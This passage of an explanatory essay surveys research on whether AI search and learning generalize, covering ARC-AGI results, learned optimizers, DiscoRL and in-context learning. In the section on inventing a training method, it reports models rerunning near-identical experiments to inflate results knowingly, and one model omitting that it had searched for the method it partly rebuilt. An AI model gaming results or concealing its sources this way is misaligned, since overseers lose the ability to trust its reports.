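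### New to the system, or new to its developers?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguished situations a system hasn't encountered from situations its developers didn't anticipate either. Suppose a noughts-and-crosses program that has never played chooses its moves by looking ahead to the end of the game. Every position is new to the program, but its programmer planned for all of them, so its perfect play mainly reflects what the programmer knew.

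The same distinction applies to GenZ-LTL. A formula that wasn't in its training is new to the trained policy, but its designers anticipated it in the sense that they included a procedure for breaking down any LTL formula.

Chollet also argued that high skill isn't evidence of generality if developers bought it. They can buy it with data, by training on so many examples that little in the test is unfamiliar, or with built-in knowledge, by writing in the rules and tricks themselves. With an unlimited supply of either, they could reach any level of skill on a given task using a system that can't do anything else. He therefore proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills. In simplified form, a system's score for reaching a certain level of skill on a task is

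generalization difficulty / (built-in knowledge + experience)

averaged over many tasks. If two programs both learn to win 90% of games at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 10 million, the first scores far higher. Chollet defined the quantities using the lengths of the shortest programs that would do the job, which no procedure can compute in general, so the formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests than as something to calculate.

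Not everyone accepts that the source of a skill matters. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks, regardless of how the system acquired its skills. They also found that models with higher scores on Chollet's tests weren't always better at practical tasks or at producing answers people preferred.

Their definition seems right for somebody who only wants good plans. A search process that works on a wide class of problems is general-purpose, even if building it took an enormous amount of data. But average performance depends on which tasks are in the distribution, and a system that got its skill from large amounts of data on those tasks may do badly when the tasks change. Chollet's question matters most for predicting how a system will handle problems nobody has thought of yet.

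Dhar and colleagues add a second measure, which is higher when a system's successes are concentrated in a narrow band of difficulty. This measure can't be used alone, because by their formula a system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond would be about 32 times as "general" as one that solves everything up to difficulty 10.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to go with his theory. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles assume only basic concepts, such as objects and counting. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder puzzles. In a study, people with no training could solve all of them.

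The best entry in the ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 24% in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score a year later was 91.25%, on puzzles the organisers had kept private. The entries had to infer rules they hadn't seen, but their developers had designed them for this type of puzzle. So in Chollet's terms, the puzzles were new to the systems but only partly new to their developers.

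ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent receives a 64 × 64 grid of colours and a list of legal actions at each step. The agent isn't told what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. The games test more than search as Wentworth defined it, because the agent has to explore, work out the rules and identify the goal before it can plan.

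People can solve all of the games. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time. To get 100%, the agent has to finish every level in no more actions than the human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisers tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

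AI scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what information the model retains. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories.

| Model | Date of result (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
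| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had put both of those models below 0.5%.

Memory accounts for much of the gap between the harnesses. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapter at every reasoning setting, including none, but no more than 62.7% with the standard harness at any setting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that keeps forgetting what it has learned about a new world has to rediscover it, and each extra action lowers its score.

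With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so its success wasn't just persistence. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. In an unfamiliar maze with guards, it built a specialised search process, starting with a program for finding routes, then adding one for combat and another for moving patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened.

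This is strong evidence that current models can handle new worlds. The test games come from a hidden set, which ARC Prize (2026) says prevents memorisation. But developers knew the format and had public games to practise on for months before the highest scores were achieved. The games are also small and predictable, with a definite way to win, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that a perfect score amounts to human-level general intelligence.

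Chollet's question about built-in knowledge also applies to some harnesses. Zeng and colleagues built one that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test them against what it has observed, and use the program to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95% with no change to its weights. Part of the increase came from rerunning games where the model had scored below 80% and keeping the better result. The harness contains no advice about any particular game, so it differs from GPS's table of connections. But its designers supplied the general strategy for dealing with an unfamiliar world, which is part of what the games were meant to test. The provider adapter supplies much less, so the high scores with it are better evidence about the models.

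### Inventing a method

A problem can be familiar in all four respects and still require an idea the solver has never encountered. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could rediscover such an idea. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method for training AI in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips (GPUs) but no internet access, and was told to develop a new technique that would beat a strong existing one.

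Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, adjusted for how much it slowed training. Epoch AI put Fable 5's gain at 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would make their methods look better. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results.

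The researchers then tried newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention the method in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for the name. Without a record of that search, its result could have been mistaken for an invention. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. None of the newer models fully matched the original, so the difficulty lay in getting the method to work as well as in thinking of it.

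This was one paper in one field, and AI has produced new ideas elsewhere, including in mathematics. The difference may be due to the quality of feedback. A computer can check each step of a formal proof exactly, whereas a training experiment takes hours and can look like a success by chance. This makes it much harder to tell reliably which ideas to keep when searching for a new training method.

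## Do learned optimizers work on tasks unlike those they were trained on?

The training methods that Epoch AI asked models to improve are also search processes. They search for network weights that do well on an objective, such as predicting the next word. People usually write these methods by hand. A learned optimizer is an update rule that researchers obtain by training, so we can use it to test whether a trained search works beyond its training tasks.

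### A hand-written step and a learned one

Gradient descent, the standard hand-written method, changes a network's weights a little at a time:

φₜ₊₁ = φₜ − αgₜ

Here φₜ is the list of weights after t steps. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does, and gₜ is its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. The learning rate α controls the size of the step. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, replace the product αgₜ with a more flexible function:

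φₜ₊₁ = φₜ − U(gₜ, …; θ)

U is a small neural network with its own weights θ, and the dots stand for other inputs, such as averages of past gradients.

Meta-training finds θ with two loops. In the inner loop, U trains a new network for a set number of steps. The outer loop nudges θ in random directions, checks which nudges lead to a lower loss at the end of the inner loop, and updates θ accordingly. After meta-training, θ stays fixed and people can use U to train their own networks.

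A learned optimizer is retargetable by construction, because a new objective reaches U through the gradients and nothing else has to change. But it may do well only on objectives like those in meta-training. For example, suppose the rule has a single learned number, U(g; θ) = θg, and every meta-training task has one weight φ and the loss ½(φ − τ)², with a different target τ each time. The gradient is φ − τ, so the outer loop settles on θ = 1, which reaches any target in one step. If we then make the loss three times as steep, every step overshoots and doubles φ's distance from the target. If we instead make it 100 times shallower than the original, the rule needs 69 steps to halve the distance.

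### VeLO and its limits

Early learned optimizers had much the same weakness. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues trained one that outperformed hand-designed methods on its training tasks and on new tasks with a similar structure. It failed when they changed the activation function, the formula each unit of the network being trained applies to its input.

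VeLO was an attempt to fix this with scale. Metz and colleagues generated a wide variety of tasks by randomly combining types of network, datasets, loss functions and sizes. Meta-training took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is a Google AI chip). They tested VeLO on 83 small tasks similar to those in meta-training. The main baseline was Adam, a popular hand-written method that adjusts the step size for each weight. For each task, they used the best of 15 learning rates for Adam. VeLO was faster on all 83 tasks, and more than four times faster on about half. On over 85% of the tasks, one run of VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 settings of a more elaborate version of Adam.

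*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) disputed this advantage after independent tests in which VeLO reduced the loss no faster than its competitors. The paper also pointed out that VeLO requires users to specify the number of training steps in advance.

A task can differ from an optimizer's training tasks in model size, training length, architecture (the design of the network) or the kind of problem. In its original tests, VeLO had both successes and failures with each of these differences.

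| What is new | Where VeLO did well | Where it broke down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model size | Medium-sized vision transformers | Models with more than about 500 million weights |
| Training length | Up to about 150,000 steps on a network that predicts the properties of crystals | 200,000 steps or more on the same problem, where even the final loss got worse |
| Architecture | MLP-Mixer, an image network absent from meta-training | A graph network in a standard benchmark |
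| Kind of task | Finding objects in photographs | Teaching a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk |

Few of VeLO's meta-training tasks used a network with as many as 25 million weights. On the ant task, the ant earned less reward with VeLO than with Adam under one training method, and under another it learned only to stand still. VeLO also performed poorly when it continued training a network that another optimizer had partly trained, because every network in its meta-training had started from random weights.

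### Larger models and longer runs

Newer learned optimizers generalize to larger models and longer training runs with far less meta-training. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) meta-trained a rule for 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks, in which a tiny network classifies 8 × 8 images over at most 2,000 steps. The rule then trained a 1.3-billion-weight language model, about a million times larger than any network in its meta-training, and outperformed both VeLO and tuned AdamW, a variant of Adam. It also trained a vision transformer for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in its meta-training, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps.

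Celo2 transfers well partly because it learns only the direction of each step. An earlier version, *Celo* (2025), also learned a schedule for the step size, and Moudgil and colleagues attribute its failure on large models to that schedule. With Celo2, users have to choose the step size themselves, as they do with Adam.

Random rescaling of the weights during meta-training was also important. In the one-weight example, measuring φ in units ten times larger makes the loss 100 times steeper, so rescaling exposes a rule to the same variation that made θ = 1 fail. Without rescaling, the loss of a small language model trained by the simpler, fully learned version of Celo2 rose from 3.81 to 4.42.

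Long runs are hard for learned optimizers because their errors build up and because meta-training that always restarts from random weights mostly gives them practice at the early steps. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) introduced ELO, which saves the network being optimized at its point of lowest loss and starts 80% of later runs from there. Early in meta-training, ELO also makes the learned optimizer imitate a hand-written one, then gradually drops this requirement.

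Huang and colleagues applied ELO to Celo2 and to small_fc, an older, simpler learned optimizer. The meta-training tasks were again four 8 × 8 image problems. The table gives the accuracy of two much larger networks after 50,000 training steps on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW (hand-written) | 75.8% | 74.0% |
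| small_fc | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| small_fc with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Celo2 with ELO also beat Muon, one of the strongest recent hand-written optimizers, on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. Training no longer collapses, but Huang and colleagues say their optimizers still transfer across model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones.

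*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) has the largest jump in training length. Its optimizer learns how to weight gradients from different periods in the past. It was meta-trained on four networks with fewer than 10,000 weights each, for 160 steps at a time, then used to train a small language model for 100,000 steps. With a gradient memory covering the whole run, it reached a loss of 3.46, compared with 3.81 for Adam, but with the 63-step memory used in meta-training, its loss was 3.82. In both versions, Adam trained the model's first and last layers. The baseline was Adam at its default settings, which is much weaker than the tuned AdamW used in the other studies.

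### New architectures and new kinds of task

With the same images and number of steps, small_fc scored about 10 points below AdamW on ResNet-50 and 42 points below it on the vision transformer. The transformer is about three times larger than ResNet-50, which may account for part of the gap. Some of what looks like a failure to transfer to a new architecture was probably due to errors building up over a long run, which the transformer tolerated less well. ELO removed the deficit on the transformer without adding any new architectures to meta-training.

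Choi and colleagues tested their learned optimizer on nine combinations of graph networks and datasets, none of which were in its meta-training. It averaged 76.5% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for Adam. On a vision transformer, it beat Adam but was roughly level with gradient descent with momentum, an older hand-written method that uses an average of recent gradients and was also run at its default settings.

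The most surprising result on a new kind of task is that Celo2 trained agents to play Atari games about as well as tuned AdamW did, while VeLO's agents stopped improving at much lower scores. Celo2's own training had used only image classification tasks. However, a hand-written reinforcement learning algorithm converted the agents' rewards into a loss, so the only change for Celo2 was in the gradients it received.

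### A reinforcement learning rule discovered by machine

Researchers have also used meta-training to find reinforcement learning rules, which determine what an agent should learn from its rewards. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule that was trained on toy environments and transferred to Atari games with "non-trivial performance". A much larger version, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

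In *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), each agent outputs a policy and a set of predictions, some of which have no meaning fixed in advance. A "meta-network" takes the agent's outputs and rewards as input and determines how the agent should change its outputs. Many agents learn this way in an inner loop, each in its own environment, while an outer loop adjusts the meta-network so that the agents earn more reward.

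Oh and colleagues trained the first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections outside its training set: ProcGen, whose games have randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks. They then added both collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested the two rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that the rule improved as they added more environments.

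Disco103 did less well in a small independent test. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tested it against DQN (the hand-designed method that Geffner compared with a planner) and a new rule discovered on 16 games whose physics and rewards came from random neural networks. All three methods trained small agents for 4 million steps. The table gives average scores over five agents, and higher is better.

| Task | Rule from random games | Disco103 | DQN |
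| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 189 | 441 | 389 |

The last four are Atari games from Disco103's own training set, so unfamiliar games don't explain its losses on Breakout and Space Invaders. But these agents were far smaller than the ones used to train Disco103, took the console's memory as input rather than the screen, and trained for much less time. Disco103 seems sensitive to the type of agent and the length of training, although scores varied a lot between agents.

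The rule meta-trained on random games did better on all six tasks than it had before meta-training, so it learned something transferable. On four unseen random games, it covered 96% of the distance between random play and DQN. It did much worse on the human-designed games, where rewards can be rarer and episodes last longer. Gaspard used a tiny budget compared with DiscoRL, so more training or more varied games might close the gap.

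Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, looked for conditions under which Disco103 fails. On Catch, a simple game, it still scored at least 80% when Luo multiplied every reward by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo wiped the rule's memory after each update, it worked only with factors from 1 to 1,000. So Disco103 can adjust to the scale of its objective while it runs, which the one-number rule couldn't do.

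Disco103 was no better than older methods at finding rare rewards. In DeepSea, an agent must make a series of correct moves before it receives any reward. With 12 moves, random play succeeds about once in 4,000 attempts. Disco103 solved this version in 12 of 15 runs, while DQN and another standard method each solved it in 11. None of the three was reliable with longer series.

Disco103 learned from agents acting alone, so teamwork is another new kind of task for it. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) compares it with MAPPO, a hand-designed method for training teams. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with Disco103 averaged 10.0 points with unfamiliar partners, while MAPPO's agents averaged 3.0. In a navigation task, MAPPO did better after short training, but Disco103 did better after training eight times as long.

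### How hand-written gradient descent compares

Gradient descent is not trained on any tasks. On any smooth loss, a small enough step opposite the gradient lowers the loss, unless the gradient is zero. Learned optimizers lack this guarantee. But gradient descent's guarantee doesn't specify how small the step must be, so someone has to tune the step size α. For the largest vision transformers in VeLO's tests, tuning the Adam settings by hand had taken more than a year.

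We should count that tuning against gradient descent, just as we counted the table of connections against GPS. VeLO was meant to remove the need for tuning, and it largely did on small tasks. Celo2 works on larger models but needs some tuning again, and Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates for most tasks. The no-free-lunch theorems allow for an optimizer that needs little tuning on the objectives people care about, but no learned optimizer has yet achieved this at large scale.

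Much of Celo2's breadth also comes from parts that people designed. It borrows a step from Muon that makes updates more even across directions, and it uses AdamW for some weights. Moudgil and colleagues compared Muon with a version of Celo2 that differed only in using the learned update where Muon uses momentum. On a 124-million-weight language model, the final loss was 3.3559 with Celo2 and 3.3564 with Muon, so the learned update added almost nothing.

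Like gradient descent, VeLO, Celo2 and the other learned optimizers that take gradients as input need a differentiable objective, one whose value changes smoothly with the weights. The number of correct answers on a test isn't differentiable. A tiny change to one weight usually leaves the count the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate how to change the weights. Programmers instead use a smooth substitute, such as the probability that the network assigns to the right answers. Disco103 accepts a wider class of objectives because it needs only a numerical reward, which the environment can calculate in any way.

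## When does learning from examples in the prompt amount to a general algorithm?

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which a language model continues with "dog". The model had read plenty of French in training and may only have needed to recognise that the task was translation, so its answer doesn't prove that it learned the task from the prompt.

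Garg and colleagues therefore trained transformers from scratch on numbers instead of text, so that they knew exactly what the training contained. Each prompt lists some inputs and outputs of an unknown function f, followed by a new input:

x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₖ, f(xₖ), x

The transformer has to predict f(x) for a function f that changes from prompt to prompt. To do well, it has to find a function that fits the examples, so we can think of this as a search over hypotheses about f.

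### Three ways to get the same answer

Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new input is 3. A network trained only on y = 2x could double the 3 without using the examples. A network that has stored y = x, y = 2x and y = 3x could apply whichever matches the examples. A third could fit a line through the origin to the examples, with a least-squares slope of (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) / (1² + 2²) = 2. All three answer 6, but their answers would differ if the examples had a slope of 2.6.

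| How the network answers | After (1, 2) and (2, 4) | After (1, 2.6) and (2, 5.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalls y = 2x | 6 | 6 |
| Picks the closest of y = x, 2x and 3x | 6 | 9 |
| Fits a line | 6 | 7.8 |

Only line fitting gives the right answer for a slope that wasn't in training, but a network with thousands of stored slopes would come very close. The experiments therefore use functions with more dimensions, where even a long list of stored functions leaves large gaps.

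In the main experiment by Garg and colleagues, each input was a list of 20 numbers and the output was a weighted sum of them. Error was scaled so that always answering zero would give an error of 1. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples in the prompt and 0.0006 after 40. Its training included 32 million functions, but using the closest of those would have given an error of about 0.2. A transformer trained on only 10,000 functions did almost as well, even though using the closest of its training functions would have given an error of about 0.5.

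However, the transformer hadn't learned exactly least squares. Tripling the inputs doesn't affect how well least squares works, but it raised the transformer's error about a thousandfold.

Transformers also learned decision trees and small neural networks from examples in the prompt. After 100 examples of a decision tree, the transformer's error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a standard method. But Garg and colleagues trained a separate transformer for each family of functions.

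### Do the layers perform gradient descent?

An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, lets each position in the input gather information from the others. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) reports that such a layer can carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

In the tiny example, let the slope start at zero, and let the loss be half the average squared error. One step with a learning rate of 0.4 changes the slope to (0.4 / 2) × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2. The prediction for an input of 3 is then

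(0.4 / 2) × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 6

Each term in the square brackets is an example's output multiplied by the product of that example's input and the new input. Attention does the same kind of calculation. It scores each example by multiplying it with the query, then adds up information from the examples in proportion to their scores.

Von Oswald and colleagues found weights that make a simplified attention layer exactly reproduce a step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. When they trained such layers on regression problems, the layers either learned those weights or made nearly identical predictions. Deeper networks improved on plain gradient descent by also transforming the inputs. The paper calls these networks "mesa-optimizers", a term from alignment research for a trained network that itself runs an optimizer.

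Such a layer learns a step size that suits its training inputs, so it can overshoot on others, as the one-number learned optimizer did. If the examples are (1, 2) and (3, 6), the same learning rate of 0.4 gives a slope of 4, and the network outputs 12 instead of 6.

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that successive layers match Newton's method rather than gradient descent, with each middle layer doing about three iterations. If both methods start with an error of one half, gradient descent might halve the error at each step, leaving 1/32 after four steps, while Newton's method would roughly square it at each step, leaving about 1/65,536. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) still describes gradient descent as the usual finding, and calls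 it natural because attention computes the products that gradient descent needs.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that this work reveals little about language models. Researchers trained the regression networks to learn from examples, whereas language models train on ordinary text. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the hand-built weights would be more than 99.99% zeros in some parts, but the real model is far less sparse. Gradient descent on a batch of examples also ignores their order, but rearranging the examples in a prompt changes a language model's answer. These objections seem strong against the claim about language models, but they don't undermine the regression results.

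Whether a network runs gradient descent or Newton's method doesn't matter much for its generality. Both methods look for the line with the smallest squared error, so a network that can do nothing else is equally narrow either way.

### How many tasks does it take?

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested when a transformer stops choosing among the tasks it was trained on and starts solving new ones. Each task was a linear function of eight numbers. They drew M tasks at random, trained the transformer only on those, and varied M up to about a million. Each prompt had up to 16 examples with noisy outputs.

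They compared the transformer with the best possible method for each kind of task. If the task must be one of the M in training, the best answer is an average over them, where a task with weights w counts in proportion to

exp(−Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² / 2σ²)

and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the task can be any linear function, with weights drawn from a standard bell curve, the best method is ridge regression, which fits the examples but shrinks the weights slightly towards zero.

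With one-number inputs and σ² = 0.25, the two methods make different predictions from the examples (1, 2.6) and (2, 5.2). If the only possible slopes are 1, 2 and 3, the average puts about 88% of its weight on 3 and 12% on 2, so it predicts about 8.6 for an input of 3. Ridge regression gives a slope of 13 / (5 + 0.25), or about 2.48, and predicts about 7.4. The researchers could tell which method the transformer resembled by measuring how far its predictions were from each method's.

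With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the average over known tasks. It did as well as possible on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its behavior moved towards ridge regression.

Training the transformer for longer on the same tasks revealed a threshold in the number of tasks. Below about 16,000 tasks, longer training made it specialise in those tasks, as we would expect of any network. Above about 33,000, longer training made it resemble ridge regression even more closely, although choosing among the training tasks would have given a lower training loss. Doubling the number of training steps put the threshold in the same place as doubling the number of prompts per step.

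Another test used new tasks, each halfway between two known ones. A transformer trained on 32 tasks did as badly on these as a predictor that averages over the known tasks. One trained on 1,024 tasks did better than that predictor, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, reaching about 65,000 tasks for 32 dimensions. A list of tasks with just five values for each weight would grow much faster, from about 390,000 entries in eight dimensions to 2 × 10²² in 32, so the network can't have succeeded by covering the space with known tasks.

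Raventós and colleagues describe the unseen tasks as fundamentally new. They are new in that no stored function solves them, but they are all linear and come from the same normal distribution as the training tasks.

### From digits to clothes

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, used a harder kind of task, image classification. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels with a random matrix and shuffling the labels. In one task, every scrambled 7 might have the label 2. The transformer saw a series of labelled images from one task and had to label the next one.

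The transformer behaved in one of three ways, depending on the number of training tasks. With few tasks, it memorised them and was accurate from the first image, so the examples made no difference. With more, it used the examples to identify which training task it had been given, and improved only on the training tasks. With at least 8,192, it also improved with examples on unseen tasks, even when those tasks used images from a different collection.

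Size also mattered. For a plain network that saw one image at a time, the number of tasks it could fit grew only in proportion to its number of weights. Transformers above a certain size could fit a seemingly unlimited number because they had switched from storing tasks to learning them from the examples. Across several designs, the amount of working memory a network had while reading the examples predicted success better than its number of weights. An LSTM, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, reached only 25% on unseen MNIST tasks, compared with 74% for the transformer.

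The next table gives the transformer's accuracy on the hundredth image, after it has seen 99 labelled ones. The transformer had trained only on scrambled MNIST. For comparison, the table includes a network trained on the same 99 examples by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each example. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Images | Transformer | SGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
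| MNIST (digits) | 74% | 70% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 62% | 51% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53% | 38% |
| CIFAR10 (colour photographs) | 19% | 15% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 15% | 10% |

This is better evidence of breadth than the regression results, because the pictures of clothes come from a different distribution than the digits. But scrambling the pixels probably helped, because it removes most of the visual differences between digits and shirts. The transformer also accepts only fixed-size inputs, and 99 examples is very few for SGD, which can keep improving over millions.

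Training on too many tasks could also prevent learning. When each training step covered only a few of them, the transformer made almost no progress for tens of thousands of steps, and some runs were still stuck when training ended. Using the same label shuffling in part of each batch removed the delay. This gave the network something easy to memorise, and general learning followed.

### Lines, waves and mixtures of the two

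Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer on both straight lines and sine waves. It identified which kind of function the examples in the prompt came from and predicted well in either case. But when the function was the sum of a line and a wave, and both contributed substantially, its predictions were erratic and didn't fit the examples. It also failed on waves with frequencies far from those common in training. Similarly, a transformer trained on linear functions that depended on only two of their 20 inputs predicted poorly when the function depended on all 20.

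Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on small neural networks, and it also learned linear functions, with an error of 0.01 after 100 examples. This doesn't show that it can learn functions outside its training family, because that family already included linear functions. The networks are built from units that output max(0, x), and max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x. Random networks would rarely have been exactly linear, though.

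Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for a less abrupt boundary in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* They treated each linear function of ten numbers as a direction in space, and trained transformers only on directions within a set angle of a fixed one. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the transformers did well inside the training region and worse outside it. Above that, they did equally well in every direction, even those nearly opposite the centre of the training region. The best possible method for the training region would have failed on those directions, because it rules out every direction outside the region.

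This is real generalization, but the 120-degree limit excludes few directions, since in ten dimensions about 94% of all directions lie within 120 degrees of any given one. When the outputs were noisy, the transition came at about 135 degrees, which covers 99%. Goddard and colleagues also found that the number of training tasks and their spread both matter. When the spread was narrow, even a transformer trained on many tasks could solve new tasks only within the training region.

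These failures show that a network can choose almost perfectly among the function families it was trained on and still be unable to combine two of them. They are not evidence that a large language model would fail on a line plus a wave, because all of these networks are tiny by current standards and were never trained on text.

### Why general learning appears, and why it can fade

The training objective in these experiments rewards memorisation. When the set of training tasks is limited, a network always gets the lowest training loss by choosing among those tasks, so it is odd that any network learns something more general.

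Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, argue that one part of a network learns to memorise while another learns to generalise, and that the outcome depends on which learns faster. More tasks slow down memorisation. On their account, this is why networks trained on more tasks shift to generalising, rather than the more obvious explanation that they run out of room to store the tasks.

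Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found roles for both explanations. Their tasks were Markov chains, random sequences in which the chance of each next symbol depends on the current one. Below a certain number of training chains, memorisation develops first. Just above that number, general learning develops first, but memorisation eventually replaces it. The general phase lasts longer as the number of chains approaches a higher threshold, where the network seems unable to store them reliably. Halving the distance to that threshold makes the phase last about four times as long. Gibson and colleagues suspect that general learning is permanent above the higher threshold.

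Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain the same pattern without a race. They studied kernel machines, simpler learners whose internal features are fixed in advance. These learn coarse facts about the training tasks before fine ones. They first learn the average task, then roughly how the tasks are spread around it. At that stage, what they have learned fits a smooth bell curve as well as it fits a few hundred particular tasks, so their predictions allow for any task. They learn enough detail to pick out individual tasks only later. On this account, the general solution is an early stage in learning the memorised one.

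A few well-chosen tasks may be enough for a network to learn a general solution. Turnbull and Simon trained a simple network on four tasks in three dimensions, with an average of zero and equal spread in every direction. It solved new tasks almost perfectly and showed no sign of memorising after a billion samples. They then trained transformers on 256 tasks in eight dimensions, far below the threshold Raventós and colleagues had found. When they adjusted the tasks to match a bell curve more closely, in the size of their tails as well as their average and spread, the transformer kept its general solution throughout training, while transformers trained on less carefully adjusted tasks began to memorise.

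This makes the threshold of 16,000 to 33,000 tasks look less fundamental. A small, well-chosen sample can closely resemble a bell curve, as a large random sample does. A model's ability to memorise also affects the threshold. For a simplified attention model, *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) puts the transition at about one training task per dimension, which would be eight tasks in this setting. Turnbull and Simon point out that such models can't represent the memorised solution.

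General learning can also fade in more realistic settings. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that transformers trained to label images used the examples in the prompt at first, then slowly switched to memorised answers, even though the examples were sufficient. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) reports a similar decline in small language models trained on ordinary text. But in one task in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025), the network memorised first and began to use the prompt only late in training.

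Researchers still disagree about whether general learning lasts when there are enough tasks. Turnbull and Simon expect their kernel machines to memorise eventually if given unlimited data. Raventós and colleagues trained a small transformer for four times as long as usual and saw no switch to memorising when the number of tasks was above its threshold. Both could be right, since a kernel machine can keep all its training data, while a transformer has a fixed number of weights. Either way, a test at one point in training doesn't show that a network will keep its general algorithm if training continues.

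### Many functions, one goal

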